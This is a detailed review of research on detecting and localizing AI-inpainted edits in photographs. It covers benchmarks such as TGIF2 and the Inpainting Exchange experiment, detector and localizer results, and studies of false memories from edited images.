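Giakoumoglou and colleagues also retrained four localizers on the dataset. Their abstract reports that "detection performance" rose by 37.4% in-domain and 26.1% out-of-domain. These figures are percentage-point gains in IoU, averaged over the four localizers, so they measure localization rather than detection. The in-domain test used photographs from the same collections as the training set. The out-of-domain test used photographs from another collection and prompts from a different language model.

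| Localizer | In-domain IoU, original | In-domain IoU, retrained | Out-of-domain IoU, original | Out-of-domain IoU, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| PSCC-Net | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| MMFusion | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| TruFor | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.47 |

Both averages more than doubled. CAT-Net gained almost nothing on the unfamiliar photographs, which Giakoumoglou and colleagues attribute to its reliance on JPEG traces. On TGIF, an older set of inpainted images, the retrained networks located edits better on average, but their average AUC for deciding whether an image contained an edit fell from 0.81 to 0.78.

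Retrained TruFor recognised 99 percent of the deceiving edits, compared with 35 percent for people. TruFor looks for traces in the image noise, which have little to do with whether an added object looks plausible in the scene. Retrained CAT-Net caught every edit, but its overall accuracy was only 69 percent, so it must have flagged well over half of the genuine photographs.

### When the new object doesn't belong

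SAGI's filter selects for both clean rendering and a sensible scene. *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (Yang, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) presents COinCO, a dataset in which most images contain an object that doesn't fit the scene. The team used Stable Diffusion to replace one randomly chosen object in each of 97,722 photographs with something from a random choice of 80 everyday categories. A random object rarely suits the spot where it lands. Three vision-language models classified each new object as in or out of context, based on its location, its size and whether it could plausibly appear with the other things in the picture. All three agreed on 73,929 images, and in 88 percent of those they classified the object as out of context.

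This oddness can help a localizer. Yang and colleagues used a vision-language model to find objects with an implausible size or position, then multiplied the localizer's probability score for those pixels by 5, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose a localizer gives an inpainted object a score of 0.15, below the usual cut-off of 0.5. If the object is a cow on the canteen table, the score rises to 0.75 and the localizer marks it. A glass of beer next to the plate looks plausible, so its score would stay at 0.15. The method improved existing localizers without retraining them.

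It is still unclear how much an edit's plausibility alone keeps people from noticing it. Yang and colleagues did not ask people to find the edits, and some of SAGI's rejected edits may have been blurry as well as implausible. But a cow on the table, unlike a beer, gives even viewers with no knowledge of forensics a reason to doubt the picture. Newer tools may also make odd edits rarer, since Yang and colleagues found that stronger models such as FLUX mostly produce objects that fit the scene and tend to be worse at producing ones that don't.

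### Remembering the edited version

Having already seen the real photograph may not protect a person from being misled by an edited one. In a 2002 study, 20 participants saw a doctored photograph of a childhood balloon ride that never happened, and half came to remember the ride at least in part. They had also done guided imagery exercises over three interviews, and Fstoppers' *How a Doctored Photo Created False Memories* (2026) attributes less than a third of the false memories to the photograph itself.

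In October 2026, several outlets reported that AI-edited pictures can plant false memories, after Pattie Maes of MIT described her team's research to the Washington Post. *AI-Generated Content Can Plant Fake Memories, Researchers Say* (Yildirim, 2026) outlines the procedure. *Un experimento del MIT demuestra cómo la IA puede manipular lo que recordamos* (Montoro, 2026) mentions 24 photographs and 200 people, which identifies the study as *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024), from two years earlier.

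The 200 participants, all US residents, spent two minutes looking through 24 photographs and then played Pac-Man for two minutes. Next they saw a second set, presented as the same pictures with a filter applied. One group of about 50 saw the originals again. Another saw a set in which Photoshop's AI tools had altered 12 of the 24, for example by changing a runner's ethnicity or adding a military vehicle. Two more groups saw five-second AI videos made from either the original or the edited pictures. Finally, everyone answered "agree", "disagree" or "unsure" to a question about each original photograph, such as whether the bride had been smiling, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

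| Second viewing | False memories (12 test pictures) | Confidence in them |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 18.9% | 4.5 |
| Videos of the originals | 23.7% | 4.4 |
| Edited photographs | 31.4% | 5.0 |
| Videos of the edited photographs | 38.7% | 5.4 |

Edited photographs produced 1.7 times as many false memories as the originals, or about 1.5 more wrong answers out of 12. The difference is roughly 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a large effect. The groups did not differ significantly on the 12 pictures that were left unedited for everyone, so the edits are the likely cause. Yildirim writes that people who saw altered images were also overconfident, but only the group that saw videos of edited pictures was significantly more confident in its false memories than the control group.

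The kind of edit also seemed to matter. With edited photographs, false memories rose from 19 to 42 percent for changes to people and from 10 to 25 percent for changes to the surroundings, but only from 16 to 21 percent for changes to objects, such as swapping a glass of water for a beer. Pataranutaporn and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory, and with only 12 edited pictures, the differences could easily reflect the particular photographs they chose.

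These results are harder to apply to news photographs. Only four of the 12 pictures were news images, although they showed the same pattern, and the researchers avoided edits that could damage anyone's reputation. Participants saw each original for about five seconds. They took the memory test in the same session, so the results don't show whether the false memories would last until the next day. Some wrong answers may not have been false memories, because a participant who had forgotten the bride's expression could have answered from the version they saw last.

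More importantly, everyone in the experiment saw the true photograph first. Most people who see a doctored news picture have never seen the original, so they have no earlier memory to distort and may believe what the picture shows. Studies of invented events are closer to that situation. Yildirim cites one from 2025 in which deepfakes and AI-written texts both gave people false memories of made-up political scandals and reduced their intention to vote.

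The second set of pictures carried a label saying that AI had enhanced them, and the edits still changed people's answers. Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that passive labels may not be enough, but every group saw the label, so we can't tell from the experiment whether it reduced the effect. "Enhanced" is also a mild word for a picture with an added military vehicle, and it might lead people to expect better colours. Axios' *Deepfakes and false memories* (2019) describes obviously doctored photographs of the 2011 royal wedding and the 2012 Olympic torch relay that influenced some viewers despite blunter written disclaimers.

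## The TGIF2 benchmark: finding the edit when the whole image has been redrawn

People missed most of SAGI's convincing edits, while a retrained TruFor caught nearly all of them. Whether software can also locate the edit depends heavily on whether the rest of the picture was redrawn. TGIF2, a benchmark from March 2026, tests this by saving most of its edits twice, once pasted back into the original photograph and once as the whole redrawn frame.

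TGIF2 extends *TGIF* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2024), a smaller dataset by the same team. *TGIF* has 74,976 images edited with the generators Stable Diffusion 2 (SD2), Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and Adobe Firefly. TGIF2 keeps those images and adds three variants of FLUX.1 and a second kind of mask, which brings the total to 271,788 images.

### Making the edits

The photographs come from COCO, a widely used collection of everyday pictures with object outlines and a caption for each scene. The team chose 3,124 of them, with at most 50 per object category. In each photograph, they masked one object in two ways, with its exact outline and with the box around it. The prompt named the object and usually added the caption. For every mask and generator, they made three versions, each from different random noise.

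The generator therefore replaces a cat with another cat, or a glass with another glass. These swaps hardly change a picture's meaning, so few of them are semantic edits. This should not matter to a localizer that looks for traces in the pixels.

Each new mask is a single rectangle placed at random, regardless of where the objects are. It is at least 64 pixels on a side and at most 60 percent of the picture's width and height. The model gets an empty prompt. In the canteen photograph, the mask might cover a stretch of wall and the driver's left shoulder.

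The 271,788 files represent about 159,000 separate edits, since most edits exist in both fully regenerated and pasted-back versions. Firefly's edits exist only as pasted-back versions, and SDXL's only as fully regenerated ones because SDXL discolours the image. TGIF2 reserves about a tenth of the photographs for testing, and their object categories do not appear in the training set.

### The same edit in two versions

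Mareen and colleagues ran eight existing localizers without retraining them. They report average F1 at a cut-off of 0.5 on edited images only, so the scores don't measure how often a localizer marks something in an untouched photograph.

| Localizer | Pasted back, object masks | Pasted back, random masks | Fully regenerated, object masks | Fully regenerated, random masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
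| TruFor | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| MMFusion | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| ImageForensicsOSN | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Mantranet | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| PSCC-Net | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| MVSS-Net++ | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| SPAN | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only CAT-Net, TruFor and MMFusion (which combines several forensic signals in one network) work well on pasted-back edits. None of the eight methods works on regenerated edits, where CAT-Net scores 0.04, barely better than a blank map.

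The averages for the two output types cover slightly different sets of generators, but scores fall just as steeply for a single generator. On SD2's edits with object masks, CAT-Net drops from 0.89 to 0.04 and TruFor from 0.83 to 0.19. Both versions contain the same generated object, so the difference comes mainly from the area around it.

CAT-Net relies on differences in JPEG history between the object and its surroundings, and TruFor relies on differences in noise. Redrawing the whole frame removes most of both differences. TruFor also examines the visible picture, which may be why it loses only part of its score.

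A test in the 2024 paper supports this explanation. Mareen and colleagues resaved pasted-back SD2 edits as JPEGs at quality 80, a fairly mild setting. CAT-Net's F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.05 and TruFor's from 0.83 to 0.32. TruFor's F1 was 0.24 with WebP, a newer format, at the same quality setting. For CAT-Net, one more JPEG save lowered the score almost as much as regenerating the whole frame. The high scores in the first column of the table therefore apply to files that nobody has recompressed since the edit, whereas pictures from social networks have usually been recompressed.

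### Random rectangles

If a localizer relied only on traces of editing, it should find a redrawn patch of wall about as easily as a redrawn glass. A localizer that scores lower on random rectangles than on objects is relying partly on which objects people are likely to edit.

On pasted-back images, TruFor falls from 0.77 to 0.72 and MMFusion from 0.68 to 0.59, while CAT-Net rises from 0.87 to 0.92. Firefly has no random masks, but leaving it out of the first figures changes them by at most 0.02. The averages also hide a difference between generators:

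| Pasted-back edits | TruFor, objects | TruFor, rectangles | MMFusion, objects | MMFusion, rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD2 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| FLUX.1 Fill [dev] | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

Mareen and colleagues conclude that TruFor and MMFusion are probably biased towards objects or their boundaries. Such a bias can't fully explain the results, because both networks perform no worse on rectangular areas edited with SD2.

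Both networks may mark likely objects when the traces are weak. Traces are weakest in regenerated images, where TruFor's F1 drops from 0.22 on objects to 0.08 on rectangles. With FLUX.1 [schnell], it drops from 0.33 to 0.09. Most of TruFor's apparent success on regenerated images therefore probably came from marking a likely object, not from detecting traces of the edit.

The rectangles in this test also came with an empty prompt, which might itself make an edit harder to find. *COCO-Inpaint* (Yan, Hong and colleagues, 2025) makes this less likely, because all five localizers it tested did slightly better on edits made without a text prompt than on edits made with one. It also found that edits with object masks were generally easier to locate than edits with random masks, even for networks trained on both. ObjectFormer, a localizer that explicitly represents objects, had an F1 of 0.61 on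 object outlines and 0.32 on random polygons.

Size and shape could matter too. A large rectangle is easier to find than a small, irregular outline, which might explain why CAT-Net improved. If so, the comparison understates how much TruFor and MMFusion depend on objects.

### Retraining on regenerated images

Mareen and colleagues then fine-tuned TruFor and MMFusion on TGIF2's regenerated training images. They left out CAT-Net because it is much more complicated to train. With both kinds of mask and equal numbers of images from SD2, SDXL and the FLUX.1 family, the average F1 rose from 0.14 to 0.75 for TruFor and from 0.13 to 0.74 for MMFusion. So regenerated images contain traces of where the edit is, even though the original networks could not use them.

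The choice of training masks made a large difference. When TruFor was trained only on object masks, it averaged 0.65 on objects and 0.50 on rectangles. Adding rectangular masks to the training data raised these scores to 0.72 and 0.78.

In one picture, SD2 had redrawn a tennis player's racket, and a version of TruFor trained on SD2's object masks located the edit fairly well. In a second version of the picture, SD2 had instead redrawn a rectangle in the background, visibly changing a sign. TruFor missed the sign and marked the racket again. Its training data contained no edited rackets, so it had apparently learned to mark prominent objects in general. In a real dispute, that result would point to the wrong part of the photograph.

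Fine-tuning also generalized poorly to generators outside the training set. The next table gives TruFor's F1 on regenerated images with object masks. The FLUX.1 column averages the three variants.

| TruFor's extra training | Tested on SD2 | Tested on SDXL | Tested on FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| SD2, object masks | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| SDXL, object masks | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
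| FLUX.1, object masks | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| All three, both kinds of mask | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

Training on SD2 helped a little with the other generators, but training on SDXL made TruFor worse on SD2 and FLUX.1 than it had been with no extra training. This drop matters less than it seems to, because the original scores probably reflected a lot of guessing, but it means that the network had learned the marks of one generator and not of regeneration in general. An analyst seldom knows which generator someone used, and new ones appear every few months. The average of 0.75 applies when the training set includes the right one.

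COCO-Inpaint shows the same problem with other networks. Yan and colleagues trained localizers on one of six generators at a time. The best reached an F1 of 0.90 on the generator it had trained on, but none exceeded 0.25 on average when tested across generators. They pool the pixels of all images before computing F1, so their scores are not directly comparable with TGIF2's. Training PSCC-Net on five generators and testing it on the sixth gave better results than training it on one, which suggests that variety in the training data helps.

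After fine-tuning, localizers find FLUX.1's regenerated edits much more easily than SD2's, and the reason is unclear. For pasted-back edits, the order is reversed, and TruFor does best on SD2. Mareen and colleagues checked whether image quality explained the difference and found no consistent pattern. SDXL altered the area outside the mask the most, with a PSNR of 18.1 dB, and two of the FLUX.1 variants altered it the least, at 32.5 dB. SD2 was between them at 27.1 dB, yet the fine-tuned networks did worst on SD2. Across all images, the localizers did slightly better on edits that an automatic model rated as more attractive.

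Specialised localizers for regenerated images, such as DinoLizer and DiffusionPrint, start from different features instead of retraining TruFor as it is.

### What whole-image detectors catch

Synthetic image detectors show nearly the opposite pattern. In the 2024 paper, Mareen and colleagues ran 12 of them on both output types. Half could recognise regenerated images, and none could recognise pasted-back ones, where the highest AUC was 0.66. These are the scores of four of the better detectors on SD2's edits:

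| Detector | Regenerated | Regenerated, then JPEG at quality 80 | Pasted back |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIMD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| PatchCraft | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| RINE (trained on latent diffusion) | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| LGrad | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

After one JPEG save, LGrad was little better than guessing and PatchCraft had lost most of its advantage. The JPEG save did not affect DIMD, but WebP compression lowered its AUC on SDXL's regenerated images from 0.94 to 0.71.

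TGIF2 repeats the test with 17 detector models, on regenerated images only. Eleven had an AUC above 0.8 on SD2 or SDXL, but only four of those stayed above 0.8 on every set of FLUX.1 images. B-Free, one of the newest, scored 1.00 on object edits by SD2 and SDXL but only 0.85 to 0.88 on those by FLUX.1. PatchCraft held up best, scoring at least 0.92 on object edits by all five generators, but TGIF2 did not retest the detectors on JPEG-compressed images, which had lowered PatchCraft's scores in 2024.

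The detectors performed about the same whether the mask covered an object or a random rectangle. This makes sense if they respond mainly to traces the autoencoder leaves across the whole frame, an explanation the Inpainting Exchange experiment tests directly.

An analyst could run both kinds of tool on the canteen photograph. If the software pasted the beer back and nobody recompressed the file, CAT-Net would probably outline the glass while the detector flagged nothing. If the software returned the whole redrawn frame, the detector might give a high score while CAT-Net's map stayed blank, and the analyst still wouldn't know whether the software had changed the drink or only sharpened the image. Enhancing an edited picture with AI afterwards, such as by upscaling it, weakens the traces that both kinds of tool depend on.

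### What tests on COCO photographs leave out

TGIF2 is one of several large benchmarks, and they differ most in which parts of a photograph they edit.

| Benchmark | Source of the photographs | AI-edited or generated images | Where the edits are |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGIF2 | COCO | 271,788 | Objects and random rectangles |
| COCO-Inpaint | COCO | About 248,000 | Objects, random boxes and random polygons |
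| OpenSDI | Megalith-10M | 150,000 | Regions named in written instructions, or the whole image |
| BR-Gen | ImageNet, COCO and Places | 150,000 | Sky, ground, walls, plants and whole backgrounds |

COCO-Inpaint has the most systematic design. For about 3,000 photographs, it includes every combination of six generators and four mask types, each with and without a prompt, which makes 48 edits per photograph before filtering.

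Wang, Huang and Hong (2025), in *OpenSDI*, use freely licensed photographs instead of COCO. Several vision-language models write the editing instructions, to imitate the variety of real users' requests. They trained every localizer on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tested it on images from that generator and four newer ones. Their own MaskCLIP performed best, but its F1 fell from 0.76 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 0.20 on FLUX.1. CAT-Net's F1 fell from 0.75 to 0.07, although the original CAT-Net scored at least 0.86 on TGIF2's pasted-back FLUX.1 edits. The two CAT-Net results are hard to compare because *OpenSDI* retrained the network on a single generator and includes wholly synthetic images.

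In *Zooming In on Fakes*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that most datasets take their masks from outlines of countable objects, so they rarely include edited sky or ground. The BR-Gen dataset includes these edits. When Cai and colleagues ran five localizers on them without retraining, the highest IoU was 0.052, and TruFor scored 0.048. After training on BR-Gen, TruFor reached 0.78 and their own network, NFA-ViT, reached 0.91.

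They attribute the low scores to training data that concentrates on objects. This is probably part of the reason, but it can hardly explain such a large gap, because TGIF2's random rectangles often cover background too, and the original TruFor located the pasted-back ones with an average IoU of 0.63. How each team processed and saved its images may matter as much as what it edited.

COCO's 80 categories include animals, food and furniture, but not smoke, floodwater or empty streets. Adding or removing one of these could change the meaning of a news photograph more than adding an animal would. TGIF2 also leaves out objects whose bounding box covers less than 64 by 64 pixels, and it leaves out knives because Firefly rejected the word as a prompt (it also rejected "frisbee"). Its object edits replace an object with another of the same kind, so it has no deliberate removals or insertions. The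 photographs are copies from Flickr of at most 1,024 pixels on a side, much smaller than a file straight from a modern phone.

TGIF2 also leaves out editors that work without a mask. Mareen and colleagues name ChatGPT's image generator and FLUX Kontext as candidates for a later version. Until then, readers can infer little from its scores about edits that people make by typing a request into a chat window.

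## The Inpainting Exchange experiment: what AI-image detectors respond to

In TGIF2, whole-image detectors seemed to respond more to the redrawn frame than to the edit itself. To test this, Nebioglu and colleagues took fully regenerated edits and restored the original pixels everywhere outside the mask, an operation they call Inpainting Exchange. In the canteen photograph, this would leave the same AI-generated beer in front of the original wall and driver. A detector that recognises generated content should still flag the picture, but most of those they tested no longer did.

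An exchanged image is the same as a pasted-back output. Nebioglu and colleagues compare it with the regenerated version to work out which part of a picture a detector's classification depends on.

### What the autoencoder does to fine noise

They hypothesize that the autoencoder weakens fine noise across the whole frame. The latent has 48 times fewer numbers than the photograph, which leaves little room for the sensor's random grain, and the decoder then redraws everything without it. A detector could therefore flag the picture by examining only the wall behind the driver.

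A short proof supports this. It treats a photograph *x* as the sum of a scene *s* and random sensor noise *n*. The encoder turns *x* into a latent *z*, and the decoder turns *z* back into a picture. If training has made the mean squared error as small as possible, the decoder's output for a given *z* is the average of all the photographs that share that latent, written E[*x* | *z*]. The law of total variance then splits the variation among photographs into two parts:

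Var(*x*) = Var(E[*x* | *z*]) + E[Var(*x* | *z*)]

The first part is the variation that remains in the decoder's output. The second is the variation among photographs with the same latent, which the averaging removes. If the latent contains no information about the noise, all of the noise's variance is in the second part, so the averaging removes it.

Suppose the scene contributes a variance of 100 and the noise contributes 9. If the output keeps the scene but loses the noise, its variance falls from 109 to 100, or about 8 percent. But most of a scene's variation is coarse, while the noise varies from pixel to pixel. In the finest detail, the scene might contribute 1 and the noise nearly 9, so the output would keep only about a tenth of the variance. The proof's conclusion is therefore about high frequencies, where the output can have no more power than the original.

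It rests on two assumptions that real autoencoders meet only roughly. They are trained to produce sharp, plausible texture as well as low squared error, and Nebioglu and colleagues describe the independence of latent and noise as "empirically motivated, not guaranteed".

In *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, however, Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025) found that photographs had more high-frequency content after passing through Stable Diffusion's autoencoders. They suggest that JPEG compression had probably removed fine detail from the originals and that the decoder filled some back in. Nebioglu and colleagues also show a grid of bright spots in the spectra of regenerated images, which a simple loss of noise wouldn't produce. The proof probably describes only part of the trace, and for a compressed photograph it may predict a loss of high-frequency content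 where there is a gain.

The experiment doesn't depend on the direction of the spectral change, because a detector needs only a consistent difference. Encoding and decoding a photograph without editing it reproduced 97 percent of the spectral change that Nebioglu and colleagues measured in regenerated backgrounds. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) likewise found that real photographs gain a generator's high-frequency features when they pass through its autoencoder, and that these features vary between autoencoders.

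### The same edit with and without its original background

The benchmark has 30,000 matched triplets, each with an untouched photograph, a fully regenerated edit and the pasted-back version of that edit. The photographs are street scenes from Cityscapes (12,041 triplets), rooms from SUN RGB-D (7,944), everyday pictures from Open Images (7,112) and celebrity faces from CelebA-HQ (2,903). The edits come from three latent diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 1.4, OpenJourney and Kandinsky 2.2. All the files were saved as JPEGs in the same way, so the format could not reveal which pictures were edited.

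Nebioglu and colleagues ran 14 published detectors on these images. They also tested two commercial services, Hive Moderation and Sightengine, on 1,000 images each. The accuracy figures below cover an even mix of untouched and edited images.

| Detector | Accuracy, regenerated | Accuracy, pasted back | Edits caught, regenerated | Edits caught, pasted back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% | 97.9% | 19.5% |
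| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% | 97.5% | 64.9% |
| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 55.4% | 89.0% | 11.4% |
| Sightengine | 92.6% | 55.5% | 86.2% | 12.0% |
| Hive Moderation | 91.4% | 54.8% | 83.4% | 10.2% |
| C2P-CLIP | 69.6% | 56.2% | 66.0% | 38.1% |
| UnivFD | 55.2% | 55.0% | 15.9% | 15.4% |

The commercial services were not guessing at random, although an accuracy of 55 percent is close to chance. Hive labelled about 99 percent of the untouched photographs real, but it also labelled about 90 percent of the pasted-back edits real. Its flags are therefore still usually right, but a verdict of "real" is almost no help in telling whether someone has pasted in a small edit. UnivFD's accuracy barely changed because it had already missed most of the regenerated edits.

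Corvi2023 appears as DIMD in the 2024 TGIF tests, which found a similar gap between the two outputs. Chen and colleagues trained their detector, DDA, on real photographs that they had passed through an autoencoder, adjusted to match the originals' high frequencies, and labelled as fake. They therefore intended it to respond strongly to the autoencoder. That response makes sense for wholly synthetic pictures, since the decoder is usually the last stage of a latent diffusion model, but with an edited photograph it shows only that the frame was regenerated.

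Two further tests make it less likely that the drop is a quirk of the experiment. In the first, Nebioglu and colleagues saved the regenerated images at JPEG quality 80. Hive still scored 88.5 percent and Sightengine 83.1 percent, so ordinary degradation lowers detector scores much less than the exchange does. The second test used the unmodified output of three widely used editors that can restore the background themselves. Corvi2023 scored 57 to 58 percent on these images and B-Free 82 to 83 percent, close to their results on the benchmark.

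### Why B-Free holds up best

B-Free's training is a likely reason for its lead. Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024), in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, started with 51,517 photographs from COCO and used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to make six fakes of each. In one, the photograph is redrawn with the same content. In another, an object is replaced with one of the same category, and in a third, with something of a different category. The other three are copies of these with the original background restored, so half of the fakes are pasted-back output. Real and fake pictures mostly show the same scenes, which keeps the network from learning to identify fakes by their subjects.

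Even so, B-Free does much better when the background has been redrawn. Nebioglu and colleagues give the share of edits it caught for four ranges of mask size:

| Share of the picture under the mask | Regenerated edits caught | Pasted-back edits caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5% | 95% | 51% |
| 10–20% | 98% | 65% |
| 20–40% | 99.5% | 90% |
| Over 40% | 100% | 99% |

The edit that added the driver's beer belongs in the first row, since its mask covers 4 percent of the image. The redrawn background must account for the gap of 44 percentage points, because both versions of such an edit contain the same generated pixels and the small size of the edit therefore can't explain it. B-Free's verdict correlated with the amount of fine detail in the original background for regenerated edits, and most with the size of the mask for pasted-back edits.

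B-Free flags 51 percent of the smallest pasted-back edits but only about 3 percent of genuine photographs, so it would be right about 74 percent of the time on an even mix of the two. Nebioglu and colleagues describe the 51 percent as chance, which is too harsh, because it would be chance only if B-Free also flagged half of all genuine photographs. B-Free misses about half of these edits, but it clearly responds to something besides the background.

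### Separating the background from the edit and the seam

A regenerated edit and its pasted-back version differ in more than the background. Pasting also creates a seam at the edge of the mask, and the combination of fresh decoder output and original camera pixels may be unlike anything in a detector's training data. To separate these explanations, Nebioglu and colleagues made variants with different combinations of generated content, autoencoded background and seam. These are the results for Corvi2023:

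| Picture | Generated content | Autoencoded background | Seam | Called fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | No | No | No | 1% |
| Photograph passed through the autoencoder only | No | Yes | No | 91% |
| Regenerated edit with the original object put back | No | Yes | Yes | 88% |
| Regenerated edit | Yes | Yes | No | 89% |
| Pasted-back edit | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Edit by RePaint, which has no autoencoder | Yes | No | No | 10% |

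The photographs in the second row had no edits or added content, but Corvi2023 still classified 91 percent of them as fake, DDA 94 percent and C2P-CLIP 68 percent. An honest photographer whose picture has gone through an autoencoder for some harmless reason could therefore have it classified as fake too.

The picture in the third row has a redrawn background but no AI-generated object, and the rate hardly changes. The seam doesn't seem to matter much either. Pictures with a seam appear at both ends of the scale, and RePaint's edits, which have no seam, score about the same as the pasted-back ones. Six other ways of joining the two parts also kept detection accuracy low, between 53 and 62 percent.

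From the third and fourth rows, Nebioglu and colleagues conclude that the generated content adds only about 1 point, compared with 78 for the background. This comparison probably understates the content's effect, because Corvi2023 already flags nearly every image with a redrawn background and a generated object can barely raise that rate. When the original background is kept, the edit and its seam raise the flagging rate from 1 to 11 percent. Corvi2023 was also correct about 75 percent of the time when given only the masked region, so the generated patch does carry evidence, but the untouched surroundings seem to outweigh it. For B-Free, the background mattered only about twice as much as the content.

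The effect also varies with the autoencoder. FLUX.1's autoencoder stores 16 numbers at each position of the latent, compared with four for Stable Diffusion's, and alters the background less. Corvi2023's accuracy on regenerated edits was 95 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 92 percent for SDXL and 88 percent for FLUX.1 Fill. This may partly explain why the detectors in TGIF2 did worse on FLUX.1.

### What 153 people noticed

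Nebioglu and colleagues also showed 153 people in ten countries 20 images each, one at a time, and asked whether each image was real or AI-edited. Participants identified 63.8 percent of the regenerated edits and 56.2 percent of the pasted-back ones, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.002). They judged 71.6 percent of the untouched photographs correctly.

People noticed a change that is supposed to be nearly invisible, and the reason seems to be faces. When the mask lay away from the face in a celebrity portrait, participants caught 70.6 percent of regenerated edits but only 55.1 percent of pasted-back ones. In indoor scenes without people, the figures were 57.9 and 57.3 percent. The decoder distorts faces slightly even when they are outside the mask, and viewers apparently took the odd-looking face as a sign of editing, although the edit itself was elsewhere in the picture.

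The 56 percent and the commercial services' 55 percent measure different things, although the paper compares them and concludes that "Humans and machines fail together". The first is the share of edits that people caught, while the second also counts correct verdicts on untouched photographs. By the services' measure, people scored about 64 percent on pasted-back edits, down from 68 percent on regenerated ones. Unlike the services, they mistook 28 percent of the genuine photographs for edited ones. People judged poorly, but restoring the background changed their accuracy far less than the software's.

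### Training on pasted-back edits

If detectors rely on the background because their training data allows it, training them on pasted-back edits should help. Nebioglu and colleagues tried this with four general-purpose image networks. Networks trained on regenerated edits reached up to 98 percent accuracy on such edits but at most 60 percent on pasted-back ones. Training on pasted-back edits raised the best accuracy on those edits to 75 percent, and the networks trained this way still scored 64 to 75 percent on regenerated edits.

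One network trained on an equal mix of regenerated and pasted-back edits scored 89 percent on the regenerated ones and 68 percent on the pasted-back ones. It scored 58 percent on pasted-back edits by FLUX.1, which was not in the training data. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 7.5 points.

Extra training on regenerated edits lowered B-Free's accuracy on pasted-back edits from 81 to 63 percent. Extra training on pasted-back edits raised that figure from 81 to 85 percent but lowered accuracy on regenerated edits by 13 points. Nebioglu and colleagues conclude that detectors need different architectures, such as networks that learn to judge each patch, and that more data of the same kind won't be enough. That seems plausible, although they tried only a few networks, all built to classify whole pictures.

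### Small edits in an earlier test

A December 2025 study had already found that detectors of synthetic images often miss small edits. In *Detecting Localized Deepfakes*, Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained three detectors on wholly synthetic pictures and tested them on more than 337,000 edits from TGIF, TGIF2 and BR-Gen. All three performed close to chance when the mask covered less than 5 percent of the picture and improved substantially above 20 percent. The best one did as well as it had on wholly synthetic images only when the mask covered about 65 percent of the picture.

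A small edit is much easier to detect if the software has redrawn everything around it, so size does not seem to be the main obstacle. On TGIF's regenerated images, where most masks are small, the same detector had an AUC of 0.96 for SD2 and 0.92 for SDXL. On all TGIF images, including the pasted-back ones, its AUC was only 0.69. B-Free's results on masks under 5 percent also support this conclusion.

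One comparison by Pandolfini and colleagues seems to contradict this, but the two groups it compares differ in more than whether the background was redrawn. Across all three datasets, the researchers' best detector had an AUC of 0.71 for what they call masked inpainting and 0.60 for full regeneration. Masks covered 56 percent of the picture on average for generators in the first group, such as LaMa and MAT, but only 5.5 percent for FLUX.1 and Firefly in the second. Pandolfini and colleagues also count Firefly as a regenerating method, although it pastes its edits back into the original. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of redrawing the background, as the matched triplets were designed to do.

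Results on local edits can also depend on details of a detector's training. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes a detector for fully generated photographs that flagged 142 of 368 local edits, while an earlier version flagged 19.

### Editors that redraw everything

Nebioglu and colleagues limit their conclusions to inpainting with latent diffusion models. They could not test closed commercial editors that redraw the whole picture, because these editors provide no mask showing which pixels to restore. They call this the main gap in their coverage, but expect them to be "a stronger case" for their explanation.

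Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since studied one of these editors, Google's Nano Banana, in *Seeing the Edit*. None of the existing tools they tested had an AUC above 0.58 on Nano Banana's edits. Three forensic networks, including TruFor, reached at least 0.987 after training on those edits. But these networks still flagged the editor's output when the researchers had undone the edit, and their AUC fell to between 0.41 and 0.70 on a second editor's versions of the same photographs.

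The researchers trained a vision-language model to draw boxes around edits, and it behaved similarly. For 65 percent of the pictures it flagged, the box covered the entire image. It also caught edits that left no visible evidence about as often as edits that did (58.5 percent compared with 60.3 percent).

As expected, Nano Banana leaves a trace across the whole picture, and networks learn that trace in preference to the edit itself. But existing tools didn't detect the trace, and learning it helped little in identifying another editor's work. A detector's score on a picture edited in a chat window may depend mostly on whether the detector was trained on that editor's output.

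### Two kinds of tool and the sensor-noise puzzle

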